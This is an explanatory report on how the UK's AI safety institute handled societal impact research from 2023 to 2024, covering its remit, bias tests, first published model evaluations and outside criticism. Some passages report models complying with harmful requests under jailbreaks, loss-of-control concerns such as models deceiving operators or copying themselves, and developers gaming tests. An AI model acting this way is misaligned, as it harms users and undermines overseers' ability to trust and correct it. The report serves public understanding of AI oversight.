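# Societal impact research inside government AI safety institutes

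## What these institutes do and what counts as societal impact research

A government AI safety institute is a public body that tests advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems and researches their risks. The United Kingdom founded the first in November 2023. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts ten other countries that have set up similar organisations, including France and Japan. A core task of these institutes is to find out whether a new AI model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a weapon. Some also do societal impact research, which studies how AI affects its users and the institutions they depend on.

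The British institute is the oldest and, by its own description, the largest. It began as the AI Safety Institute and became the AI Security Institute in February 2025; both names are abbreviated AISI. Its staff are researchers inside a ministry, which until 2026 was the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In July 2026 the UK government announced, in a fact sheet on *Machinery of Government changes*, that it was dividing up that department's work and moving AISI to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. On its website AISI reports funding of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and over £15 million for grants to outside researchers.

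### A research body without legal powers

AISI can report its testers' findings to the developer, ministers, allied governments or the public, but it is not a regulator and cannot keep a system off the market as a medicines regulator can with a drug. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, states that the institute would not determine regulation, declare any system "safe" or bear responsibility for decisions to release one.

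AISI also cannot require companies to provide their models. Much of its standing rests on pre-deployment testing, or testing models before their developers release them, which in the UK requires the developer's consent. Companies have often consented. In an April 2026 answer to Parliament, the minister Kanishka Narayan said AISI had tested over 30 models, before or after release (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). It is less clear how much companies disclose along with their models. AISI claims privileged access to their development approaches, but The Star reported in *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that AISI's researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained.

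Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing press reports, write that in September 2026 the White House asked the leading American developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI went 17 days without its early access. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to Parliament on 12 October, Narayan (2026) described weeks of work with the companies and the US government to keep that access. He added that AISI's scientists were now evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

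Companies have no legal duty to cooperate, which the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee considers a gap. *Guardrails for growth* (2026) points out that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access before release nor any action when a company and the government disagree about a model's safety. The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research group on data and AI, had gone further in July. It called for a dedicated regulator that could compel access and set conditions for release, according to *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) from MLex, a regulatory news service.

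Ministers reply that a law could backfire. The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC on 6 December that the UK might pass one and lose the models as a result (Constantin 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*). Officials also fear that AISI could lose its early access to American systems if a new regulator were created. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, answers that Parliament can still set terms for AI sold in Britain. The disagreement depends on how much developers want the British market, which nobody has tested. The September episode does not settle it. Relying on goodwill failed even though no British law had provoked the companies, but the pressure came from Washington, and a British law would not bind the White House.

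The UK is not close to requiring companies to hand over unreleased models. The nearest bill is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was due back in the House of Lords on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Narayan has suggested using it to improve the reporting of AI incidents and near misses, which would fall far short of such a requirement.

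Company cooperation matters less for societal impact research than for the rest of AISI's work, because anyone can recruit volunteers to use a chatbot already on the market without the company's permission. But researchers do need the companies to provide records of how millions of customers use the product.

### Two questions about one chatbot

Researchers could ask whether a chatbot that a company is about to release can help someone hack into a computer network, or whether it changes how its users vote, spend their money or feel. These two questions call for quite different research.

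The chatbot in this example runs on a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The defence think tank RUSI gave GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as examples in *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026). By October of that year AISI was testing Gemini 4 Argon, so the models that count as frontier change within months.

The hacking question belongs to capability testing, which measures what a model can do in a dangerous area such as hacking, biology or acting on its own. *Our Research Agenda* (2025) describes the AI Security Institute's procedure. Staff first work out with government cyber experts which kinds of attack would do serious harm and which skills a model would need to assist in them. They then set the model tasks of rising difficulty, up to roughly the level of a professional. When the agenda was published, the institute had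 more than 80 automated tests of this sort, quick enough to run on a model before its release. Automated tests often miss a model's best performance, so specialists in cybersecurity and AI also work with the model directly and record how little human help it needs to finish a task.

A test like this can produce an answer quickly. In April 2026, AISI evaluated Claude Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, and showed that it could exploit security weaknesses, Reuters reported in *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). AISI was the only non-American body with access and published its results within a week, according to *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, an article from the transatlantic policy think tank CEPA.

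Testing a model alone can't show whether it changes how people vote. To find out, researchers usually run a participant study, which is an experiment or survey with human volunteers, often assigned at random to different AI systems or to none. For example, 1,000 volunteers might rate their support for a policy from 0 to 100. A computer randomly picks 500 to discuss the policy with a chatbot, while the other 500 chat with it about cooking. Everyone then rates the policy again. If average support rises by 6 points in the policy group and 1 point in the cooking group, the estimated effect of discussing the policy is the difference, 5 points. This comparison works because random assignment makes groups of this size similar on average in everything except the conversation.

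Even when an experiment of this kind gives a clean result, the shift may fade in a week. People outside the laboratory may never discuss the policy with a chatbot, or may do so while friends and newspapers argue the other way. Sociotechnical evaluation tries to address this by assessing an AI system together with the people, organisations and setting in which it is used. In the founding paper, the department wanted such evaluations for effects that are "diffuse and hard-to-measure". In *Safety first?*, a May 2024 blog post, the Ada Lovelace Institute urged AISI to evaluate AI more often in particular contexts, jointly with the regulators of each sector. For a chatbot in a benefits office, that would mean measuring how often it makes mistakes, and also looking at whether staff check its answers and whether claimants can get mistakes corrected.

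Capability testers and societal impact researchers also differ in what they count as a good measurement. Capability testers try to find the most a model can do in skilled hands, since a single capable attacker may be enough to cause a disaster. Societal impact researchers mostly want to know how ordinary use affects people, how many it affects, and which ones. A small effect that reaches tens of millions of users can matter more than a dramatic one that appears only under laboratory conditions.

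Whether a study uses volunteers does not determine which of the two fields it belongs to. AISI's cyber researchers planned experiments in which novices attempt hacking tasks, some with an AI model and some with only the internet, to measure how much the model's capabilities help them. In another AISI study, volunteers and a chatbot play a game in which a "detective" tries to work out from conversation whether the other player is lying. The game measures how well AI can deceive people, which sounds like societal impact research, but AISI's stated reasons for studying this include loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct or stop an AI system.

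### The subjects, and how the list has changed

Societal impact research is the study of how AI systems affect users and institutions, as opposed to what a model can do in a test. The definition is loose, and at least nine subjects have been included in it at some time. AISI's planners treated these subjects differently in 2023 and 2025.

| Subject | What researchers ask | Founding paper, 2023 | Research agenda, 2025 |
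|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | Does the system treat social groups differently? | Listed | Absent |
| Privacy | Does it expose or extract personal information? | Listed | Only as a possible aim of manipulation |
| Persuasion | Can a conversation change beliefs or choices? | Listed | Listed |
| Emotional dependence | Do users form bonds that leave them open to manipulation? | Implied by "psychological impacts" | Listed |
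| Misinformation | What does false or machine-made content do to public trust? | Listed partly as trust, partly as deliberate misuse | Listed as mass AI-generated content |
| Jobs | Does AI unsettle the labour market? | Only in the minister's foreword | Listed |
| Fraud | Does AI make deception for money easier? | Implied by "cyber-criminality" | Treated as crime |
| Overreliance | Do people trust AI where they should check it? | Absent | Listed |
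| Market instability | What happens when many AI agents interact? | Absent | Listed |

The 2023 list reads as a set of harms that an AI system might do to a person or group, such as discrimination or invasion of privacy. By 2025, more of the entries concerned failures in large systems such as markets and critical infrastructure, and two AISI teams shared most of the work. Changes in the technology surely explain part of the shift. Few people had AI agents acting for them in 2023, so there was little reason to worry about how large numbers of agents might affect a market. But these changes do not explain why bias was missing from the later list, since it was still a problem.

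Some subjects also fall under more than one heading. Persuasion appeared twice in the founding paper, among the societal impacts and among the abilities that malicious actors could exploit. On AISI's website, manipulating humans comes up in the description of research on autonomous AI, while influence on people's views has its own entry. The total number of "societal" projects can change a good deal depending on how such work is classified.

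### Five yardsticks

Societal impact research is marginal if an institute could drop it without changing what it tests or advises, and mainstream if it has a secure place in the institute's plans and someone with power acts on the results. Five measures can help show which it is, but none is complete.

The written remit is the easiest to check, because governments publish and date it. It shows what ministers and directors will commit to in public, so a change in its wording is significant. But a remit is a promise of future work, and the founding paper often qualifies its plans with "may" and "likely". A subject may also be dropped because somebody else is already working on it, rather than through neglect. AISI chooses risks partly by severity and partly by whether a government research body is the right one to work on the remedies, and its founders told it to concentrate on research that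 universities and companies were not doing.

The way an institute divides staff and money between subjects would show its priorities better than any mission statement, because with a fixed budget it has to take a researcher away from one subject to add one to another. AISI's public account of itself gives totals but doesn't break them down by team. Even with a breakdown, comparison would be rough, because a study with thousands of paid volunteers and a week of automated hacking tests involve different expenses, and a social scientist on the payroll may be designing experiments for the cyber researchers.

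Including societal impacts in pre-deployment testing matters because the developer can still change the model before its release. If AISI's testers routinely checked new models for their effects on users, that would be strong evidence that the institute took those effects seriously. The absence of such checks would be only weak evidence that it did not, because testing before release has a deadline, while emotional dependence may take weeks to develop and effects on employment may take years. As early as 2023, the department expected AISI to do part of its societal evaluation after release, using usage data and incident reports. A quick automated check for bias would also count as including societal impacts in testing, although it would reveal little about how an employer's hiring system treats real applicants.

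Outsiders can judge the quality of published research as well as its quantity, because they can read the methods. But The Star reported that AISI keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain government agencies and companies, and AISI's own agenda omits the details of its work on dangerous science. AISI probably withholds a larger share of its research on weapons and hacking than of its research on chatbots and loneliness. If so, a count of public papers would overstate how much of the institute's effort goes to societal research.

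AISI's agenda lists three ways for its research to have an effect: informing policymakers, turning results into shared standards, and working with developers to make their models safer. The most direct evidence of such effects would be a rule, a piece of official guidance or a product change whose makers credit a particular finding. This evidence is scarce for reasons that have little to do with the value of the research. Advice to ministers is often confidential, companies seldom explain why they changed a model, and a decision usually has several causes. AISI also cannot compel anyone to act, and in July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute complained that all of AISI, including its cyber testers, is disconnected from regulatory action. A shortage of decisions based on societal research would therefore be informative only when compared with the record of AISI's cyber findings, which also lack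 legal force.

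## November 2023 to February 2024: societal impacts in the UK institute's founding plan

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the institute on 26 October 2023 in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023). He named weapons, terrorism, crime and the remote chance that humanity could lose control of AI as dangers of the technology. But he said the institute would explore all the risks, "from social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme. The UK government's press release for the opening on 2 November, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, repeated this almost word for word. It added that the institute would supply technical tools for regulation, such as a way to check an AI system's training data for bias.

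This breadth was probably useful politically, because people who doubted that AI could ever escape human control still had a reason to want an institute that tested for bias. In her foreword to the founding paper, the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, wrote that some AI risks were already harming people, while the existence of others was contentious. She also quoted the mathematician I.J. Good on the value of sometimes taking science fiction seriously.

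### One priority of four

In the founding paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology gave AISI four areas for its early evaluations:

- **Dual-use capabilities:** how much a model could help malicious people, for example with cybercrime, disinformation campaigns or getting hold of weapons.
- **Societal impacts:** how AI affects people and institutions as its use spreads.
- **System safety and security:** whether a model's safeguards hold up against people who try to break them.
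- **Loss of control:** whether a model can deceive its operators, copy itself or adapt to human attempts to intervene.

The department's list of societal impacts covered AI's psychological effects, harm to privacy, persuasion and manipulation, bias in a model's outputs and reasoning, systemic discrimination, and effects on democracy and on public trust in institutions. It did not explain how biased outputs differ from systemic discrimination, but the distinction matters for testing. If a model writes a weaker job reference for a woman than for an equally qualified man, a tester can find that biased output quickly. If thousands of employers rely on the same model, women may be disadvantaged across a whole occupation, and testers could not measure the extent of that disadvantage by testing the model alone.

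The department justified this work by arguing that current systems were already causing such harms, and that the harms would probably grow as AI spread. Its definition of AI safety included them because it covered deliberate and accidental harm to individuals, groups or nations, whether physical, psychological, social or economic. The paper's research ideas included ways to reduce the "filter bubble" effect of personalised assistants, which tend to show people only what they already like or believe.

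The case for including societal impacts in the institute's work was weaker in one respect. The department argued that only governments could run national security evaluations, because these require highly sensitive knowledge, but it could not make the same argument about testing for bias. Societal impacts was the only one of the four areas for which it named British organisations already doing relevant work: the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two university research programmes, BRAID and Responsible AI UK. The department meant AISI to build on their work, which would have given it a head start. But the founders also wanted AISI to concentrate on neglected research, so the existing work could later become a reason to leave the subject to others.

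### Testing after release

The department planned to test models for societal impacts before release and to draw on usage data and incident reports afterwards. Usage data record what people do with a system. They could show, for example, that teenagers were using a homework assistant as a therapist, which its testers would probably not have thought to check. Incident reports describe particular cases in which something went wrong.

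Usage records show what people asked and what the system answered, but seldom what happened to the users afterwards. Incident reports describe consequences, but only when somebody notices a harm and reports it. Bias is especially hard to catch through incident reports, because a person who receives poor advice from a chatbot can't see the better advice it gave somebody else.

The founding paper was vague about where the data would come from. The department suggested several possible ways to share information, including a process for academics and the public to report harms from AI systems already in use, and help with collecting and sharing data on usage. It did not firmly commit to either, and companies would take part voluntarily.

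Companies accepted the principle of testing for societal harm. AISI opened on the last day of the AI Safety Summit, which the UK hosted at Bletchley Park. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement from that day, ten countries and the European Union joined companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI in backing government involvement in testing. The UK government said this meant collaborating to test the next generation of models, before and after release, for risks to national security, safety and society. But a company could honour that agreement by giving testers access to its model, without sharing any records of its customers' conversations.

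### Who was to do the work

AISI's first researchers came from the Frontier AI Taskforce, a team inside the same department with initial funding of £100 million. In its first progress report, on 7 September 2023, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) announced that Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang would develop "social evaluations" on secondment from the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit they had founded to develop new ways of governing technology. The other early partners worked on different risks. The security company Trail of Bits studied hacking, and the non-profit ARC Evals assessed whether models could act and copy themselves without human help.

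The taskforce's advisory board initially had seven members, including three national security officials and two prominent AI researchers. Another member, the family doctor Helen Stokes-Lampard, was there to speak about how AI was changing work such as medical diagnosis.

By 30 October the taskforce had 11 partner organisations. Hogarth (2023), its chair, summed up their expertise as biosecurity, cybersecurity and deceptive behaviour by AI. In the full text of that second report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) also announced that Rumman Chowdhury, a specialist in social harms, would develop its work on societal impacts and on what it called safety infrastructure. She ran Humane Intelligence, had led a machine learning ethics team at Twitter, and had just helped lead a very large public event where people probed AI models for flaws.

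About three months later, Chowdhury had left. In the third progress report, *AI Safety Institute*, published on 5 February 2024, Hogarth (2024) wrote that AISI and Chowdhury had agreed to find other ways of collaborating, "in part so that she can continue to focus on her other projects". The words "in part" imply other reasons, but Hogarth gave none. The trade association techUK called her departure a "notable loss" in *Third Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute* (2024). Her departure is not good evidence that AISI was losing interest in social harms, because David Krueger, who had helped to set up the institute and works on AI alignment, left at the same time, and Hogarth named a new head of societal impacts in the same report.

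This was Chris Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford who had worked with the AI company DeepMind since its early days. He became one of AISI's three research directors, so societal impacts had a leader at the top level of the research staff. The other two directors were Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher from Google DeepMind, and Yarin Gal, a machine learning researcher from Oxford.

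Hogarth mainly measured the institute's growth by its researchers' total years of experience in frontier AI, which had risen from 150 in November to 168 in January. This measure could miss expertise relevant to societal impacts. For example, a psychologist who had spent twenty years running experiments on persuasion, but had never worked in frontier AI, would add nothing to the total.

### Repeating a study of image models

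The institute's first societal research predates Summerfield's arrival. At the Bletchley summit, the taskforce gave ten-minute demonstrations of four kinds of risk, including societal harm. In its evaluation plan of 9 February 2024, the AI Safety Institute (2024) published summaries of several demonstrations, including two tests for bias. It warned that they were never meant as robust research. They were meant to show politicians and other visitors what current AI could do.

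That warning also applied beyond the societal work. For one of the misuse demonstrations, experts compared a language model's performance on hacking tasks with that of specialists, but nobody measured how well novices would do without the model, so it was hard to tell how much it would help them.

One of the bias tests repeated an experiment on models that generate images from text, described in *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (2022). Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion short requests such as "a photo of the face of a poor person" and generated 100 images for each. The "poor person" had dark skin, and the "attractive person" had features close to a white ideal of beauty.

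For occupations, the researchers also compared the images with American labour statistics. To classify the faces consistently, they used CLIP, which represents each image as a list of numbers. They ran it on photographs of people who had stated their own race and gender, and calculated an average for each group. They assigned each generated face to the group with the closest average. This method classified 99% of the generated "software developers" as white, compared with 56% of software developers in the United States. The model exaggerated a real imbalance, which the researchers call stereotype amplification.

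Rewording the request did not reliably help. When Bianchi and colleagues asked for "a white poor person", most of the faces still had darker skin, sometimes with blue eyes added. DALL·E, an OpenAI model with protections against stereotyping, produced a range of skin tones for occupations. But when they asked it for "a disabled woman leading a meeting", the disabled woman appeared to be listening to someone else.

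The AI Safety Institute gave the same requests to a newer and wider range of models and kept the first 12 images from each. Picture quality had improved, but the stereotypes remained. In some cases, the prompt "a poor white person" still produced mostly non-white faces.

Keeping the first 12 images prevented the testers from picking the most shocking ones, but it also left them with a small sample. If 6 of 12 faces had dark skin, the model's true rate could plausibly be from about 20% to 80%. With 50 out of 100, the range would narrow to about 40% to 60%. Twelve images are enough to show that a stereotype has survived, but usually too few to show whether a new model is somewhat better or worse than an old one.

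### Career advice for invented teenagers

The institute designed the other test itself, to look for allocative bias, a system's tendency to treat social groups differently when allocating opportunities or resources. An insulting picture may do harm that is hard to measure, but AISI wanted a case in which bias could plausibly cost somebody money. It chose career advice because some careers pay more than others.

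The AI Safety Institute first generated profiles of teenagers with various academic interests, hobbies and personalities. It then made versions of a profile that differed in the teenager's sex or in the parents' occupations, with occupation used as a proxy for social class. The language model played the part of the teenager's friend, as some companion apps do, and recommended a main career based on what it had learned during the friendship. The testers recorded how often it recommended each career.

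They published figures for one teenager, who was interested in French and history.

| Parents | Diplomat | Historian | Other careers |
|---|---|---|---|
| More affluent | 93% | 4% | 3% |
| Less affluent | 13% | 74% | 13% |

This design is strong because the researchers controlled everything about the teenager and changed only the parents' background. In real life, richer and poorer teenagers also differ in their schools, their grades and what they have heard about diplomacy, so a gap in the advice they receive could have many causes. AISI didn't name the model or say how many answers each percentage was based on. But even with 30 answers per version, chance would almost never produce a gap of 80 percentage points, so the parents' background changed this model's advice to this teenager.

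The model steered the poorer teenager towards becoming a professional historian, which usually requires a doctorate and therefore long, expensive training. Family money does affect which careers are realistic, because it can support years of poorly paid training, but that is a weak defence of the model's answer in this example.

It is less clear how common such gaps are. AISI offered the French and history student as an example, and a team preparing a ten-minute demonstration has good reason to choose a vivid one. AISI reported that models could give biased advice by sex as well as class, but gave no figures for sex and no average across its profiles.

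Later studies suggest that the class effect was real but that its size depends heavily on the set-up. Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models*, used the same basic design on a far larger scale. They asked six models to act as school counsellors, varied only the label on the student, and scored 243,000 multiple-choice answers from 1 to 4. When the models had almost no other information about a student, the label "low-income" lowered the average score for plans after graduation by 0.59 points compared with an unlabelled student, and "affluent" raised it by 0.39.

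These gaps shrank when the researchers added facts. Across the socioeconomic labels, the average effect fell from 0.31 points with the label alone to 0.08 with average grades and attendance added. GPT-5.2 showed very little bias, while Grok 4.1 Fast showed the largest gaps between classes. AISI's account of its profiles mentions interests, hobbies and personality but no grades. Including the teenager's grades might well have narrowed the gap between diplomat and historian.

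Even the direction of the bias can change with the task. *Where Should I Study?* (Shailya, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) asked models to recommend universities. Mistral's suggestions for students described as "low-class" had reputation scores 41% lower than its suggestions for "high-class" students. But *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2025) gave four models the job of admitting students and found that they favoured poorer applicants, even after accounting for academic performance. The preference grew stronger when the models had to explain their decisions. A model might therefore recommend less reputable universities to a poor student but favour the same student when deciding admissions. AISI's test supports a claim about advice, but it doesn't show that language models are biased against poorer people in general.

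The test also did not show that anybody lost money. It covered only the model's answer, and a teenager would lose money only if they mentioned their parents' jobs, asked for advice, believed it, acted on it and ended up earning less. The test also lacked a human comparison. According to research that Adamczyk and colleagues review, teachers also tend to expect less of students from poorer families, so a biased chatbot might be better or worse than the adviser it replaces, or no different. Adamczyk and colleagues ran a much larger experiment themselves, and they say that only studies of systems in actual use could show whether the bias leads to harm.

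### From bias to psychology

The AI Safety Institute recognised part of this problem. In its February plan, it wrote that it would follow the bias tests with evaluations closer to how people use AI, including studies of users. It was preparing rules on ethics and data protection for research with human participants, and Summerfield's team would include behavioural and social scientists as well as engineers.

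User studies could have answered some of the questions that the career test left open, for example by giving students from different backgrounds the same chatbot and seeing whose plans changed. But AISI planned to focus on psychological and "epistemic" effects, meaning effects on what people know and believe. Summerfield's background in the science of the mind may have influenced this choice, though the founding paper had already listed psychological impacts and persuasion.

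The plan also redefined societal impacts, which remained one of four areas for testing before release, now alongside misuse, autonomous systems and safeguards. The area covered the direct impact of advanced AI on individuals and society, including how interacting with AI affects people and which tasks they use it for at home and at work. This definition was broad enough to allow research on discrimination or privacy but did not mention either, whereas the founding paper had named both three months earlier.

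The institute's general list of evaluation methods was of little use to Summerfield's new team. Even the studies involving human users examined how much AI could help malicious people do harm. The team would have to develop its own methods for studying how AI affects ordinary users.

By October 2024, AISI was illustrating societal impacts by asking how far AI can manipulate people's beliefs and whether its advice is safe and beneficial. The definition no longer mentioned bias, which the institute formally dropped as a subject four months later. A chatbot that steers poorer teenagers away from careers in diplomacy could still count as giving bad advice.

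## 2024: the first published model tests, the first critics and the first grants

AISI published its first test results on 20 May 2024, in the week of the second international AI summit, in Seoul. In April it had tested five large language models, the kind of AI that runs chatbots. All five were already in public use, but AISI (2024) identified them only by colour names such as Red and Purple. The results covered hacking, chemistry and biology, the models' ability to act as agents, and the strength of their safeguards. They did not cover societal impacts, although the institute's February plan had listed them among its four areas for testing.

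The hacking tests were puzzles in which a model had to find a hidden piece of text. The best models solved more than half of the 83 puzzles meant for high-school students but did poorly on the 12 meant for university students. On more than 600 chemistry and biology questions, most models did about as well as human specialists, who had up to an hour per question and could search the web. Two models, acting as agents, finished 20% to 40% of the software tasks that would take an expert less than an hour, but no model finished a longer task. The models' safeguards were weak against simple "jailbreaks", prompts that get round a model's training to refuse harmful requests. When AISI used them, the models answered almost every harmful question at least once in five attempts.

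Near the end of the post, AISI acknowledged that people might use the models in ways it had not anticipated, leading to harms that its tests could not detect. It said that studying AI's direct effect on users was important and that it had begun such research. But its plans for expanding the tests, which it tied to its "highest-priority risk scenarios", covered only the same four fields. In Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*, AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, called the results a small part of its approach and said the institute would concentrate on risks to national security.

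AISI had published only some of its results, so the gap does not prove that Chris Summerfield's societal impacts team had run no tests. The team was also only a few months old.

### Two joint tests with the United States

Later that year AISI and its American counterpart, the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI, called US CAISI since June 2025), jointly tested two models before their release. These were an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October, and OpenAI's o1, released in December.

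In their technical report on Claude, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) listed four fields of testing: biology, hacking, software and AI development, and safeguards. For o1, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) tested only the first three. Neither list included societal impacts.

AISI seems unlikely to have run societal tests on these two models and kept the results private. It withheld its own biology findings on both models, but the institutes still listed biology among the fields they had assessed. They would probably have listed societal impacts too.

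The closest thing to a societal test was part of the safeguards work on Claude. AISI had written 115 requests for direct help with criminal activity, in consultation with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. It tested Claude on a subset covering suicide, self-harm and harm to others, fraud and identity theft, and illegal sales. With one jailbreak, Claude complied 72% of the time on a single attempt, and it complied with 85% of the requests at least once in five attempts.

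This test provides little evidence about fraud or self-harm as social problems, though both are subjects for societal impact research. The graders recorded whether Claude complied, but did not check whether its answer was accurate. The test also assumed a user determined to defeat the safeguards, whereas a person in despair is more likely to hint at it during a conversation about something else. For that person, it matters whether the model detects the hint, how it responds, and whether weeks of such conversations leave them better or worse off. A test of fraud as a social problem would likewise have to estimate how many more people lose money because of the model.

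Even the hacking results were inconsistent. *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, the summary by US AISI and UK AISI, gives o1 a score of 36% on AISI's "cybersecurity apprentice" tasks, against 46% for the best earlier model, but the full report gives o1 46% as well. A reader can't tell whether o1 was worse than the best earlier model at this level or equal to it.

### What AISI said it was testing

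In November 2024 AISI's director, Oliver Ilott, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, wrote in *Our First Year* that the institute had evaluated 16 models. They also listed the sets of tests it had built, which covered cyber-attacks, chemical and biological misuse, autonomous agents, safeguards and "the impacts on society", but the published results do not match that list.

| Field | Results of May 2024 | Joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Joint test of o1 | First-year account |
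|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Published | Published | Published | Listed |
| Biology or chemistry | Published | US results only | US results only | Listed |
| Agents or AI development | Published | Published | Published | Listed |
| Safeguards | Published | Published | Not part of the test | Listed |
| Societal impacts | None | None | None | Listed |

AISI may have tested some of its other models for societal impacts without publishing the results. Ilott and Leung explained that AISI could not release everything because its results often contain sensitive material. That is a good reason to withhold the details of a weapons test, but a weaker one to withhold a finding that a chatbot gives bad advice about debt, although companies might object to its publication.

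The meaning of "impacts on society" had also broadened. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024), AISI wrote that its societal impacts team now considered whether AI could enable crime and "social destabilisation". The requests written with the Home Office would fit that description, though AISI did not say which team had produced them. If the societal impacts team produced them, Ilott and Leung's claim is accurate, but some of the "societal" testing was about what criminals could do with a model, which the founding paper had put under misuse.

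AISI's testing procedure would have made other kinds of societal research difficult to include. It was piloting a three-tier system that began with automated tests, which took a few days. If these found something worrying or surprising, specialists would spend a week or two examining the model more closely. Only a large jump in capability or a further worrying result would lead to the most thorough studies, which could involve human volunteers and take several weeks.

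This order makes sense for hacking, because a model that fails easy puzzles is unlikely to break into a bank's systems. It works badly for emotional dependence, because if no automated test can detect that users are becoming attached to a chatbot, the slower study that could detect it will never be run. AISI recognised the general problem and wrote that it did not know how often the quick tests would miss something that the slow ones would find.

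It was also considering doing most of its testing on "proxy" models, which are similar to the one about to be released but available earlier. That would suit societal research, because volunteers could use last year's chatbot for months and testers would then only have to check whether the new one differed in some way that mattered. But it would be hard to know in advance which differences matter. For example, a slightly warmer tone might greatly change how lonely people use a model without affecting its ability to hack.

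AISI also published a September 2024 survey of public attitudes to human-like AI, which was societal research but not a test of a particular model.

### The Ada Lovelace Institute's case

The first detailed criticism came on 17 May 2024, three days before the first results, when the Ada Lovelace Institute argued in *Safety first?* that AISI's approach was failing to provide proper assurance that AI systems were safe. The Ada Lovelace Institute had spoken to dozens of people who worked on testing AI or on safety in other industries, such as pharmaceuticals. It published the fuller research in July in *Under the radar?* (2024), which drew on a literature review and interviews with 16 experts from AI companies, testing firms, universities and civil society.

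Its main argument was that safety is not a property of a model, so testing the model alone cannot establish it. People use a model as part of a product, which combines it with an interface, instructions from the company, other software and a setting. Suppose a model gets the dose wrong in 2% of its answers about medicines. In a hospital where pharmacists check every answer and catch nine in ten errors, 2 wrong doses per 1,000 answers reach patients. In a phone app with no pharmacist, 20 do. A tester who examined only the model would report the same 2% error rate in both cases.

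The Ada Lovelace Institute also argued that companies can game the tests by training a model on the questions in advance or by choosing the tests on which it does well. It thought that existing methods were especially poor at assessing how AI affects minority communities, which is a serious weakness when testing for bias.

The tested model may also differ from the one in the product, and small changes can alter a model's behaviour unpredictably or override its safety features. For the o1 test later in the year, US AISI and UK AISI received a version that lacked some of the protections planned for the public release and had trouble using software tools. The institutes adapted their tests to compensate and made no claims about how any other version would perform.

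The Ada Lovelace Institute thought the voluntary system made these problems worse. It cited reports that three of the four major developers had failed to give AISI access to their latest models before release. When companies gave access, testers could usually send prompts to the model but could not inspect its training data. Many of the people the Institute consulted also thought that current tests served companies better than the public. Companies have commercial reasons to measure performance and look for embarrassing failures, but less reason to look for harm that spreads slowly through society.

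In the comparison it emphasised most, the Ada Lovelace Institute likened AISI's position to testing new drugs against standards the manufacturer wrote, with no regulator able to refuse approval.

It proposed two main changes. The first was for AISI to work with sector regulators to test products in the places where people use them. AISI could begin with the AI tools that the government was piloting, such as Red Box, an assistant for officials, and study how the tool affected its users. The second was for Parliament to pass a law giving AISI and the regulators the power to demand access to models, training data and documentation, and to block or withdraw unsafe products. It gave voice cloning, which criminals were already using for fraud, as an example of a product that might deserve blocking.

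The Ada Lovelace Institute estimated that an established safety regime typically costs more than £100 million a year to run, and suggested that the industry might have to pay fees towards it. AISI's budget, which covers research and testing but no regulation, is now £66 million a year.

The Ada Lovelace Institute ranked three ways governments could use tests by how workable each was at the time: exploring risks first, investigating a particular model or company second, and deciding whether a model may go on sale last. Yet in May it had said that testing is meaningful only if a regulator can refuse approval before a product reaches the market. If the tests cannot show that a product is safe, it is unclear what the regulator should base its decision on.

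One possible answer is that a test can reveal a danger even if it cannot prove safety. A regulator that sees a voice-cloning tool imitate a stranger from a few seconds of audio can act without a complete science of evaluation. The law could also require developers to prove their products are safe, as it does with drugs, but harmless products might then wait a long time for evidence that nobody yet knows how to produce. For most societal harms, the power to withdraw a product or change its conditions of use would probably be more useful than the power to approve it, because much of the evidence appears only after release.

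### Where AISI and its critics disagree

AISI had partly answered the criticism before anyone published it. In its February 2024 plan, it wrote that its tests were not comprehensive, that it did not aim to designate any system as "safe", and that it served as "a supplementary layer of oversight". When it published results in May, it stated that they gave no assurance that a model was "safe" or "unsafe". In October it explained that the science was too young for certification, and in November Ilott and Leung wrote that AISI's tests were not "government safety certificates".

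AISI also accepted much of the argument about context. In its *Fourth progress report*, published on the same day as the first results, Hogarth wrote that many of the risks would come from deploying a model "in a given context" rather than being inherent in the model.

AISI and the Ada Lovelace Institute agreed that testing a model cannot show that a product is safe. AISI's disclaimers made clear that it was not issuing certificates, but they did not answer the Ada Lovelace Institute's complaint that nobody in Britain was doing the job that certificates do in other industries. A supplementary layer of oversight is useful when there is a main layer, but Britain had no binding rules written for advanced AI. Sector regulators existed, but the companies decided whether to release their models.

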